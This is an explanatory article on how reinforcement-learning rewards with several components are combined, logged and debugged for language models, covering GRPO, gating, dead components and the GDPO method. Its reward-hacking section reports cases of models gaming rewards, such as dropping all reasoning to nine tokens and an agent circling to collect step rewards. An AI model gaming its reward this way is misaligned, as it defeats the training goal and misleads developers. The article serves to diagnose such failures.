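# Per-component reporting and aggregate scores for reward functions with several terms

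## How a reward with several components is built and reported

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a reward function gives the output a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after a model has learned to imitate text, to improve its mathematics, code, use of software tools or conduct towards users.

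Many reward functions grade several things at once, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it follows the required format. Each separately computed part is called a component, and the function combines its components into a single number, the aggregate score. Per-component reporting means recording each component separately as well, because the aggregate score can rise while one component contributes nothing.

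### From prompt to update

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes the training cycle. The training program picks a batch of prompts, and the model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each one. The rollouts for one prompt form a group. The reward function scores every rollout, and the algorithm turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than the others in its group. The update then adjusts the model's weights, and the updated model writes the next batch of rollouts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

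In this cycle, the designers' intentions reach the model only through the reward number. If the reward function scores an output wrongly, the update adjusts the weights according to the wrong score.

The algorithm in most of the work discussed here is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the model's own size to predict how well an attempt should go, and measures each attempt against the prediction. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average:

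1. Sample a group of rollouts for one prompt.
2. Compute the reward of each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
5. Raise the probability of the tokens (the word fragments a model writes) in rollouts that came out positive, and lower it for those that came out negative, with a cap on how far any single step can push.

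Steps 3 and 4 give the advantage of rollout *i*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose four attempts at a maths question score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, taken over all four, is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Because every attempt answers the same question, comparing their scores cancels out the question's difficulty. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

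### Why designers use several components

A reward for correctness alone leaves other qualities of the output unspecified. DeepSeek-AI added an equally weighted format reward to its accuracy reward so that the model would put its reasoning inside designated tags. The resulting model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For the next model, the team added a language reward, defined as the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but the team kept it because it made the output easier to read. For general requests, the team added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

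In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used two rewards to train models to call software tools, one for the right call and one for the right output structure. For mathematics, they rewarded correctness and staying within a limit of 4,000 tokens. For programming, they added a third reward for code that runs without errors.

Other components are added to correct unwanted behavior. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) worked on medical multiple-choice questions, where models had started stating the answer inside the reasoning block without any reasoning, or reasoning outside the block. They subtracted a separate penalty from the reward for each behavior.

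Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues (2026), in *OCRia-1 Technical Report*, describe a model that transcribes document pages and a reward with thirty-four components, twelve of them penalties. They justify the penalties by arguing that a reward made only of positive scores does not lower the score of an output that repeats itself or runs past the end of the page.

### Weights and gates

The usual way to combine components is a weighted sum: multiply each component r_k by a fixed number, its weight w_k, and add the results. Many designers also put a gate in front of the sum. A gate is a condition or factor that cancels or shrinks other components unless the rollout meets it. With one gate over everything, the reward is

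R = g · Σ w_k r_k

A hard gate takes only the values 0 and 1. A graded gate can also take values in between, so a partial failure removes part of the credit.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses both. To train models that reason in Cantonese, it sets the reward to R = m · g · (0.5t + 0.5a), where t is the task score and a is the average of three auxiliary terms about the amount and length of the reasoning and the answer. The format gate g is hard, so an output that does not begin with exactly one non-empty reasoning block scores zero. The gate also rejects fillers such as "none" and "null", because an earlier version of the smaller model had skipped the reasoning in 64.5% of samples. The factor m is graded, and for a Cantonese prompt its language part is 1 for Cantonese, 0.1 for Mandarin-style written Chinese and 0 for text mostly in the Latin alphabet.

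They multiply by the language term because averaging it in would give it too little weight. As a fourth auxiliary term in the average, language would have carried one eighth of the total, while a correct answer carried half. A model could then have raised its total by giving up the correct language to get a correct answer. Under multiplication, a correct answer in the wrong language keeps either a tenth of its score or none of it.

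In a common variant only some components sit behind the gate:

R = Σ (ungated) w_k r_k + g · Σ (gated) w_k r_k

*StructReward* (2026), on reasoning about images and text, combines three reward terms. Correct format adds 0.10 and a correct answer adds 0.25. The largest term, with a weight of 0.75, rewards steps that match a reference solution, but it is gated, counting only if the answer is correct. A well-formatted response therefore scores 0.10 if its answer is wrong and 0.35 if its answer is right but none of its steps match.

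Rangapur and colleagues gate seven of their thirty-four components, the ones that score content, by output length. Apart from a small allowance for short pages, these components keep full credit while the output is between about 0.6 and 1.5 times the reference length. Credit falls to 0.3 for very short outputs and to zero for outputs four times too long. For short outputs the team relies on this gate alone, because a direct penalty could rank an empty page above one with half the text.

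Hard gates did better than graded ones in one study and worse in another. *H²R* (2026) compared three versions of a mathematics reward that gives credit for intermediate steps. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.65% accuracy with a hard correctness gate, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. These accuracies exactly match 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the gaps may rest on few questions. The share of wrong answers that still had high step scores was 0% with the hard gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 34.2% with no gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), which aimed to shorten answers without losing accuracy, found that where the task score is continuous, hard thresholds did worse than multiplying by the score and produced overly short responses. The two results are compatible, because multiplying by a task score that can only be 0 or 1 is already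 a hard gate. The choice between hard and graded gates arises only where answers can be partly right.

A component fires on a rollout when it returns something other than its default value, which is usually zero. Its firing rate is the share of rollouts on which it fires, and its conditional firing rate is the same share among only the rollouts where its gate is open. A component that never fires is dead, either because its detector is broken, its gate stays shut or the model never meets its condition. For a penalty, a firing rate of zero is ambiguous, because clean output and a faulty detector both produce it.

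### A worked example

Take a model that answers factual questions and must cite its sources. Its reward is

R = g(0.6c + 0.3k + 0.1b)

Each variable is either 0 or 1. The format gate g is 1 when the output contains exactly one complete answer block. The component c is 1 when the answer is correct, k is 1 when a cited source supports the answer, and the brevity component b is 1 when the answer stays within a length limit. A rollout that meets all four conditions scores 1.

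Suppose the question is when the Suez Canal opened. Rollout A puts "1869" in a proper answer block, keeps it short and cites nothing:

R = 1 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.7

Rollout B gives the same year, cites an encyclopedia entry that confirms it and is just as short, but never closes the answer block:

R = 0 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0

A person would probably prefer B. If A and B made up the whole group, the mean would be 0.35 and the standard deviation 0.35, so A would get an advantage of +1 and B of −1, and training would make uncited answers like A's more likely. (A pair with unequal rewards always comes out at +1 and −1, however wide the gap, which is one way the normalisation loses information.)

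Real systems use similar rewards. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) describes a reward for factual question answering with three weighted parts: correctness, format and support from a body of text. The format part is a weighted term, not a gate, and it includes the length penalty. The support part gives credit to individual sentences.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes it to compression, meaning that the reward is a simplified stand-in for what people want and training optimizes the stand-in.

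*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to reason about two research ideas and then name the better one, with a reward that had one component for the final label and one for the format. Late in the run, around step 24,000, the outputs grew very long and the reward dropped sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward climbed back to roughly its earlier level. Nine tokens were enough for the format and the label, but the outputs no longer contained any reasoning.

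On the reward curve, this looks like a drop followed by a recovery, but the plot of output length revealed the hacking. The case is fairly mild, since the model apparently kept choosing the right idea about as often as before. It still counts as hacking because the training was supposed to produce reasoning, and neither component measured reasoning.

### Three audiences for one score

The trainer, the engineer watching a run and the reader of a published result each use the score for a different purpose.

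A GRPO trainer needs one number for each rollout. Some other trainers take more than one, such as the method of Liu and colleagues, which normalises each component separately. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification*, a guide for its NeMo Gym library, therefore has the reward function return the same scores in three forms: a single total, a dictionary of components for trainers that can use one, and a separate numeric field per component for the evaluation report. The separate fields are easy to leave out, and the report does not include scores from the dictionary. If an engineer fills in only the dictionary, a multi-component trainer still has everything it needs, but the report shows only the total.

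The engineer works with averages over many rollouts, which give less information than single scores. In the question-answering example, each combination of c, k and b gives a different sum, so any single reward above zero identifies which components contributed to it. An average of 0.7 could mean that every rollout is like A, correct and brief but without a citation, or that 70% of rollouts are perfect and 30% are malformed. In the first case the model needs to learn to cite, and in the second it needs to learn to close its answer block. In NVIDIA's own illustration, a mean reward of 2.6 out of 3 is made up of 0.8 for the right tool call, 1.0 for valid arguments and 0.8 for clean format, but scores of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 would give the same total.

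Training software reports components separately only if the engineer sets it up to. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used training library, logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function, the weighted total, and the fraction of samples whose group has no spread in reward. If an engineer writes R = g(0.6c + 0.3k + 0.1b) as one function, which is the natural way to code a gate, the log shows only the combined reward, without separate values for g, c, k and b.

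Published results usually include a held-out metric, a measure of success that is not part of the training reward, but seldom the reward itself. DeepSeek-AI, for example, reported that DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That is better evidence of ability than any reward curve, but it does not show which reward components produced the gain. Rangapur and colleagues list all thirty-four components and break their main benchmark result of 0.87 into 0.92 for tables, 0.85 for charts, 0.83 for formatting and 0.90 for plain text. They leave out the weights, which they reset for each run, so an outsider can see where the model is strong but cannot recompute the reward. Cheng and colleagues print their equation with its weights and have released the environments that calculate it, so anyone can rescore a rollout and see which components contributed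 to its reward.

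## How a component can stay at zero while the total rises

Suppose the program that checks citations in the question-answering example has a bug and returns k = 0 for every rollout, including those that cite a good source. The formula R = g(0.6c + 0.3k + 0.1b) stays the same, and training runs without an error.

Before training, half of the model's outputs contain exactly one complete answer block, so g averages 0.50. Among these valid outputs, 40% are correct and 50% are short enough. An invalid output scores zero, so the mean reward is the share of valid outputs multiplied by the average score among them:

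0.50 × (0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.50) = 0.145

After training, 95% of outputs are valid, and among those 60% are correct and 95% are short enough:

0.95 × (0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.432

The mean reward has almost tripled. Some of that is real progress, since the share of all outputs that are both valid and correct rose from 20% to 57%. Better formatting alone would have raised the reward to 0.276, accounting for about 45% of the gain. Better answers account for another 40% and shorter ones for 15%. Citations account for none of it, which the reward curve doesn't show.

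Now take a model with a different policy (the field's word for how a model behaves) and a citation checker that works. Its outputs are as often valid and as often short, but only 40% of the valid ones are correct, and 40% cite a source that supports the answer:

0.95 × (0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.432

| | g | c | k | b | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, dead checker | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.145 |
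| After training, dead checker | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.432 |
| Citing policy, working checker | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.432 |

The scores match because 20 points of correctness and 40 points of citation support each add 0.12 under these weights. A user would notice the difference, since one model is right more often and the other gives evidence for its answers.

Because the checker is broken, the k column is zero whether the model never cites a source or always cites one. The citing policy would score only 0.318 with this checker, so an engineer who chose between the two models by reward would reject the one that cites. The fault also caps the reward at 0.7, and a run that levels off there looks just like one in which the model has reached the limit of its ability.

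### Parser and field mismatches

A reward function needs the model's output and usually a data record with the reference answer. A component can stay at zero if either one doesn't match what the function requires.

In NVIDIA's tool-calling example, each data row has an `expected_call` field that holds the call the model should make. According to the guide, the request parser keeps only the fields that the request class declares and silently drops the rest. An engineer who parses rows into the basic class therefore loses the reference answer before scoring starts. Code that then reads the missing field directly will crash, but code that substitutes an empty default will find no match and return zero. The guide's own extended class defaults to an empty dictionary, so a row with a misspelled field name would also get through parsing.

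Only the correctness component needs `expected_call`. The other two check that the arguments are well formed and that the output is a single call with no extra text. The total could therefore rise to 2 out of 3 even if every weather call had the wrong city.

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) reports a similar fault in training a model that writes long-term memories. In one part of the training, a second model, the teacher, supplies the learning signal. The teacher's replies lacked the values this step needed, but the requests still counted as successful, and the model learned nothing from them. The paper concludes that a missing field must raise an error. Ordinary tests can miss such faults because they often pass inputs directly to the scoring code and skip the path real data takes to reach it.

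On the output side, the usual cause is the code that extracts an answer from the model's text. Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that a mathematics reward of zero on correct answers is almost always an extraction failure. For example, the model writes a half as a typeset fraction where the reference has 0.5, or puts the final answer outside the expected box. Verma recommends a comparison tool that recognises equivalent mathematical forms, and a log of rejected answers that look right. The citation checker could fail in the same way if it accepted only web links and the model cited books by title.

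Engineers now also ask language models to write reward functions, and the models make the same type of mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) lists misunderstanding the environment's interface as one of two recurring failures. Once the prompt described the whole interface, every generated function passed an automatic check for undocumented fields and invalid action names. Such a check would still miss a function that reads the right field but misinterprets its contents.

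### Missing values and errors scored as zero

A correct detector can also fail to run. If the surrounding code turns the failure into a zero, the model gets the same score as if it had behaved badly.

LiveRL's *Rewards & Throughput*, a troubleshooting page for a system that trains coding agents, describes one such failure. The tasks came from SWE-rebench-V2, a collection of software repair problems, and each task's setup downloaded the grading code from GitHub. On the team's cluster, the download failed because it ran inside an isolated container with no route to GitHub, and the container management software only logged a warning. The grading code folder stayed empty, so the grader could not import its parser, the test script exited with an error, and the system wrote a reward of 0. Every rollout got 0, even though the agent's own tests appeared to pass.

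The fix was to download the code once to shared storage and attach it to every container. To confirm the repair, the page lists three things to look for, in order: the parser file inside a container, the line in the test output that marks the start of the results, and rewards above zero.

LiveRL's reward here was a single number, so it stayed at zero when the download failed. If the reward had also included format and length components, the total could have risen while the failed component stayed at zero.

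Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also train coding agents, and in *LEGO-RL* they describe environment failures that made the reward independent of the agent's actions. They package the test software into each task in advance, so that grading does not depend on the network, and make setup fail immediately when something is missing. They give rollouts that crashed for technical reasons zero weight in the update, but keep rollouts in which the agent ran out of time or steps, since those reflect its behavior.

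It is easy to confuse a model's bad action with a platform failure, in either direction. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* reports that its system marked failed writes as complete and saved them as empty. The system also made the opposite mistake, classing the model's malformed output as an environment error, so bad actions disappeared from training. The paper's rule is that a bad action must earn a low reward, while a platform failure must never count as something the model did.

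Verma's chapter on reward traps covers the reward function that returns None, Python's marker for "no value", which the trainer silently scores as 0. Verma advises requiring the function to return a number and treating None as a fatal error during development.

Hugging Face's trainer no longer quite fits that description. In the documentation for its development version, written when 1.6.0 was the latest stable release, None means that the reward does not apply to the sample, so the trainer leaves that reward out. The source code in *grpo_trainer.py* converts None to a "not a number" value, which it skips both when adding the weighted components and when averaging that component for the log. The trainer prints a warning only when every reward function returns None for the same rollout.

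Verma's warning still holds for the sum, because skipping a term and adding zero give the same total. But the logged mean differs, because it leaves out skipped terms. Suppose the citation checker returns None whenever it cannot download the cited page, which happens on 90 of 100 rollouts, and approves 8 of the other 10. The log then shows a mean of 0.8 for citations, but it would show 0.08 if the checker returned zero for the failed downloads. The model receives the same rewards in both cases, so a component can have a high logged mean even when it is missing from most rollouts.

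### Closed gates

A component behind a gate contributes nothing until the gate opens, however well its detector works. Many reward functions also return early when the gate is shut, to save time, and then the zero in the log means the detector never ran. In the citation example, half of all the zeros for k before training would come from outputs the checker had not examined.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a gate that two components form by multiplication. The model reviews the recorded steps of an AI agent and marks each one as correct or incorrect. For a run that failed, the step score is R_c × R_i, where R_c is high when the model leaves correct steps alone and R_i is high when it catches real mistakes. A model that marks every step correct gets R_i = 0, and the product is zero. If no attempt in a group catches a mistake, the whole group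 scores zero and training gets no signal from it. The team therefore added a term for the right overall verdict on the run:

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

A successful run has no mistakes to catch, so R_step is 1 if the model marks every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

The verdict term gives the model something to learn from early on, but it also lets the total rise while the gate stays shut. If half the runs in a batch failed, a model that always gets the verdict right but never marks a step as wrong scores 0.3 on each failed run and 1.0 on each successful one. Its mean score is 0.65, even though it has not located any mistakes. Averaging R_step over the whole batch hides the problem too, because the successful runs alone bring that average to 0.5. The zero is visible only when R_step is averaged over the failed runs alone.

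### Conditions the model never meets

Sometimes the detector works and the gate is open, but the model never does what the component rewards. Reinforcement learning can make an output more likely only after the model has produced it.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this with a graph search task that the starting model never solved. Denser rewards, incentives for varied outputs, and better ways of assigning credit to parts of an answer did not get the model past zero. After they added easier problems to the training data, without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the original hard task.

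A behavior that a model rarely produces can be almost as hard to reinforce as one it never produces. If a model cites a source in one output out of 10,000, and each training step uses 512 rollouts, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, then only about one step in twenty contains a citation. But every step contains both short and long answers, so brevity gets a steady signal. Because citations add words, the brevity component may even make them rarer.

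*When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes a generated reward function for a small grid-world puzzle that gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and collected a high total reward, but solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. The reward for finishing worked, but the step reward left the agent little reason to pursue it.

### Data to which the component does not apply

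A component may be meant for only some of the prompts, and the code that picks those prompts can be wrong. An example in Hugging Face's documentation appears to contain this mistake. It shows how to train on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems, with a separate reward function for each. The data labels the programming problems "code", but the programming function tests for "coding", so it returns None on every row.

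The mathematics function also returns None on programming rows, as it should, so those rollouts have no valid reward. The trainer would warn about this and give each one a total of zero. The mathematics function gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If half the rows are mathematics and the model goes from always wrong to always right, the mean reward rises from −0.5 to 0.5 while the programming rows stay at zero. Adding a format reward that covers every row would remove the warning, because each rollout would then have a value from at least one function.

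When a component applies to only a few rows, its mean is low even if the model performs perfectly. If one question in twenty calls for a citation and the checker scores the others as zero, a model that always cites when it should gets a mean of 0.05. An engineer needs the number of eligible rows to interpret that figure.

### Clipping

Clipping limits a reward to a fixed range, usually to keep extreme values from destabilising training. A component can fire and still have no effect if the clip removes its contribution.

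*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward function for a single calculus problem whose answer is 117. An exact answer earns 1.0, a known near miss of 118 earns 0.6, and anything else earns partial credit for the reasoning. Because models learn to repeat early steps that earn partial credit, a response that goes in circles without reaching the answer loses 0.3. The final reward cannot go below zero, so a response with partial credit of 0.5 loses the full 0.3, one with 0.1 loses only 0.1, and one with no credit loses nothing. Weak responses therefore receive little or no penalty for repetition, and a new model with little grasp of the problem produces mostly weak responses.

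Setting the upper limit of the reward range too low can cause the same problem. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, part of another training library, can rescale rewards from one range to another and clamp them, which means replacing any value outside the range with the nearest limit. An engineer might measure the total reward while the citation checker was broken, see a maximum of 0.7, and set that as the top of the range. If so, repairing the checker would achieve little. A correct, short answer scores 0.7 without a citation and 1.0 with one, and the clamp would make these equal. The log would show nonzero values for k, but citations would increase the reward only for answers that were wrong or too long.

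### The saturated component

A saturated component returns the same non-zero value on every rollout. It makes the total look better but, like a dead component that always returns zero, gives no information about which rollout should score higher.

In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted a log in which one training step shows a total reward of 1.686, made up of 0.686 from a reward for using a hint and exactly 1.0 from a format reward. The format reward supplied 59% of the total, but if its maximum is 1, as is usual for format rewards, every output in the batch earned it in full, and all the differences in total reward between outputs came from the hint reward.

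Saturation can be a good sign that the model has mastered a format, but it can also come from a detector that approves everything. If a bug passes an empty string to the length check in the citation example, every answer counts as short enough and b is always 1. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* reports a related fault, in which the program gave every text segment the same score because the table linking scores to segments was missing.

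A component's mean reward alone cannot show whether the component is stuck at zero. In Verma's example, a group with rewards of −1, 1, −1 and 1 has the same mean as a group of four zeros but still carries a learning signal. A component that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, like those in Hugging Face's example, averages zero when the model is right half the time, even though the component is working correctly.

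### "Has not fired" and "cannot fire"

If a component's log contains only zeros, the component either *has not fired* or *cannot fire*. If it has not fired, the right rollout would still produce a nonzero value, and the model needs a reason or an opportunity to behave differently, such as easier problems or a prompt that asks for sources. If it cannot fire, something between the model's output and the score is broken, and the component returns zero for every rollout. More training will not fix this, so an engineer has to repair the reward function.

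The citation component k can stay at zero because its checker is broken or because the model never cites. To find out which, an engineer can write a correct, short answer with a supporting citation and run it through the scoring path. If k is 1, the checker works and the model has not been citing. If k is 0, the engineer has either found the fault or written a bad example, and can check the example by reading it. Collecting more rollouts does not distinguish the two causes, because a model that never cites would get zeros from a working checker too.

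The test response has to follow the same path as training data. LiveRL's grader would probably have passed on a laptop with an internet connection, and an engineer who typed in the reference answer by hand would not notice that the request parser drops `expected_call`. Each cause has its own telltale observation:

| Cause | Can the component fire? | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser or field mismatch | No | A good response scores 0 on the training path, and the extracted answer or reference field is empty |
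| Error scored as zero | Not while the error lasts | The same response scores 1 on a machine where the detector can run |
| Closed gate | Yes, but the gate cancels it | The component is non-zero when the engineer scores it with the gate forced open |
| Condition never met | Yes | A handwritten response scores 1, and the model's own outputs contain nothing like it |
| Component does not apply | Only on eligible rows | A count of eligible rows is zero or very small |
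| Clipping | Yes, but the clip removes its effect | The reward before clipping differs from the reward after it |

A penalty should be tested on a bad response. If an output that repeats the same paragraph ten times gets no repetition penalty, the absence of penalties in training is not evidence that the outputs were free of repetition.

### Failures nobody measured

Almost all these causes leave evidence that an engineer could have collected. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines its title term as a condition in which a system is failing but its measurements look the same as they would if it were healthy. The blindness is *incidental* if some available signal could show the failure but nobody has set up the measurement, in which case the remedy is to add the missing monitor. It is *structural* if no function of the available signals could show the failure, so detecting it requires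 a different kind of evidence, such as human judgments.

This framework comes from one independent researcher, and the line between its two types is less firm than the definitions suggest. Bajaj's main example of structural blindness is a bug in Hugging Face's trainer, which used the average ratio over the whole sequence instead of a separate ratio for each token. Bajaj writes that no measurement during training could have revealed the bug without comparison against an outside specification. Yet the paper's summary table lists an audit of the per-token ratios as another way to detect it, which makes the blindness seem incidental. The supporting data do not help with reward functions either, since they consist of 50 failures of deployed systems, 14 of them synthetic composites.

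A reward function that adds up c, k and b has already computed k, so failing to notice that k is a dead component, always zero, is incidental blindness that one extra line in the log would fix. An engineer can't tell from the firing rate alone whether the zero comes from the model or the checker, but can find out by submitting test responses.

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* reports that rules searching for particular strings to judge a text's meaning produced a plausible aggregate reward. Such a component can reward the wrong texts while firing at a believable rate and giving full marks to a well-chosen test response. To detect this, a person or a judge has to read the texts and compare their verdicts with the component's.

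## What group-relative training does with a summed reward

Scoring faults like these also affect what the model learns. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so a component can influence training only when its value differs within the group.

To see why, write a rollout's reward as r_i = s_i + u, where u is a component with the same value for the whole group and s_i is everything else. The group mean also rises by u, so subtracting the mean removes it:

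r_i − mean(r) = (s_i + u) − (mean(s) + u) = s_i − mean(s)

Adding a constant also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so the advantages are the same as they would be without the component. A dead or saturated component therefore has no effect on training.

The rule applies to each group separately, so an average over the whole run can hide its effect. Suppose the model cites a source in every answer about history and in no answer about chemistry. The citation component k averages 0.5 over an even mix of the two subjects, which looks like a half-learned skill. But each group contains rollouts for only one question, so k is either 1 or 0 for the whole group and has no effect on training.

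A component that is stuck at one value can still affect training if a gate multiplies it. If b is stuck at 1 in the reward g(0.6c + 0.3k + 0.1b), the last term becomes 0.1g. Malformed outputs don't get that 0.1, so in a group that mixes valid and malformed outputs, the brevity component acts as a small extra reward for format.

### How different rewards produce the same advantage

Components that do vary can also lose information when the reward function adds them up. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with two rollouts and two components, each worth 0 or 1, so that a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 1 and 2 give the same pair. (The Suez Canal example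 gave ±1 because it divided by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues divide by the group size minus one.)

A rollout that satisfies both components therefore gets no stronger push over a complete failure than a rollout that satisfies just one.

Larger groups preserve more of the differences in size, but the breakdown by component is still lost. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained image-captioning models at Apple with rewards for accuracy, coverage and language quality. They prove that, with the other rollouts held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends on its components only through their total. If the totals match, an accurate but clumsy caption gets the same advantage as a fluent one with mistakes.

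Responses with equal totals should get equal advantages if the designer chose the weights as exchange rates between qualities. But weights often don't work as exchange rates in practice, because a component's influence within a group depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. In the tool-calling experiment of Liu and colleagues, correctness ranges from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, so correctness can have far more influence at the same weight.

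### Normalising each component separately

The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, or GDPO. It changes the order of operations:

1. Normalise each component k within the group: A_k,i = (r_k,i − mean(r_k)) / std(r_k)
2. Multiply by the weights and add: A_i = Σ w_k A_k,i
3. Normalise over the whole batch: Â_i = (A_i − mean_batch(A)) / (std_batch(A) + ε)

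Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The values in each group already average zero after step 2, so step 3 in effect only rescales them. This rescaling keeps the advantages from growing as designers add components, and some of the team's runs failed to converge without it.

| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages under GRPO | Under GDPO, before step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
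| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Equal totals | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO now distinguishes the pair 0 and 2 from the others, but it recovers less than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts that each total 1, with one component scoring (1, 1, 0) and the other (0, 0, 1), and write that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. With equal weights the advantages are all zero, because the normalised components are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which add up to zero for every rollout. Two equally weighted components always cancel in this way when every rollout in the group has the same total, so separating the rollouts takes a third component or unequal weights.

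### The tool-calling and coding experiments

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four rollouts per question. They ran each method five times and tested the trained models on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark of tool use. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
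|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO was more accurate on both models, by 2.6 and 1.7 points. Its format gain on the larger model was only 0.6 points, and without the spread between runs we can't tell whether that is more than noise.

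The third row is a published example of a total that rises while one component contributes nothing. Without the division, the correctness reward rose about as high as it did under GDPO, but the format reward never improved. An average of 0% over five runs means that no run learned the format. Liu and colleagues plotted the two rewards separately, so the failure is visible in their curves.

The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B, 24,000 programming problems and 400 training steps. With two components, the share of tests passed and a length reward that counts only for fully correct code, GDPO passed between 1.1 and 3.3 points more tests than GRPO on four benchmarks, and exceeded the length limit about as often. The team then added the third component, for code that runs without errors:

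| Benchmark | Tests passed, GRPO / GDPO | Over the length limit, GRPO / GDPO | Code with errors, GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 68.1% / 67.8% | 11.2% / 8.5% | 20.3% / 18.8% |
| CodeContests | 65.6% / 65.6% | 19.3% / 15.8% | 3.9% / 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 69.5% / 69.4% | 16.9% / 13.6% | 2.5% / 1.8% |
| Taco | 44.4% / 45.1% | 14.7% / 10.6% | 30.0% / 28.0% |

With three components, GDPO no longer led in tests passed, and its gains were in length and errors. Liu and colleagues do not state how many training runs produced these figures, so they are weaker evidence than the tool-calling averages.

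On AIME mathematics problems, all three models lost accuracy during training, but they lost less with GDPO than with GRPO. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for instance, fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO, while its share of answers over 4,000 tokens fell from 85.6% to 2.1% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO. On some of the other mathematics benchmarks, the two larger models were slightly more accurate with GRPO.

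### What GDPO does to dead and rare components

GDPO cannot help when k is 0 on every rollout. Each difference from the mean is then zero, and so is the standard deviation, so the first formula as written gives 0/0. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) adds ε to that denominator as well, which makes the result zero. In the paper's example, a format reward that equals 1 throughout a group also becomes zero.

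A component that fires rarely gets a very large score when it does. If it fires once in a group of eight rollouts, its mean is 0.125 and its standard deviation is 0.354, so the rollout on which it fired scores (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single success in a group of G rollouts scores (G − 1)/√G, which is 3.75 for a group of 16. If half of a group of eight satisfies the component, each success scores only 0.94. The size of the reward doesn't affect the score, so a checker that returns 0.01 once and 0 seven times produces the same 2.5 as one that returns 1 once and 0 seven times.

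The arithmetic is also the same whether the component fired correctly or because of a bug. For example, the citing model might give eight answers, all valid and short. Four are correct and cite nothing. The other four are wrong. Three of these cite nothing, but a faulty checker credits the fourth with a supporting citation.

| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Under GDPO, before the batch step |
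|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, no citation | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| One wrong, citation credited by mistake | 0.4 | −0.13 | 0.18 |
| Three wrong, no citation | 0.1 | −1.14 | −0.67 |

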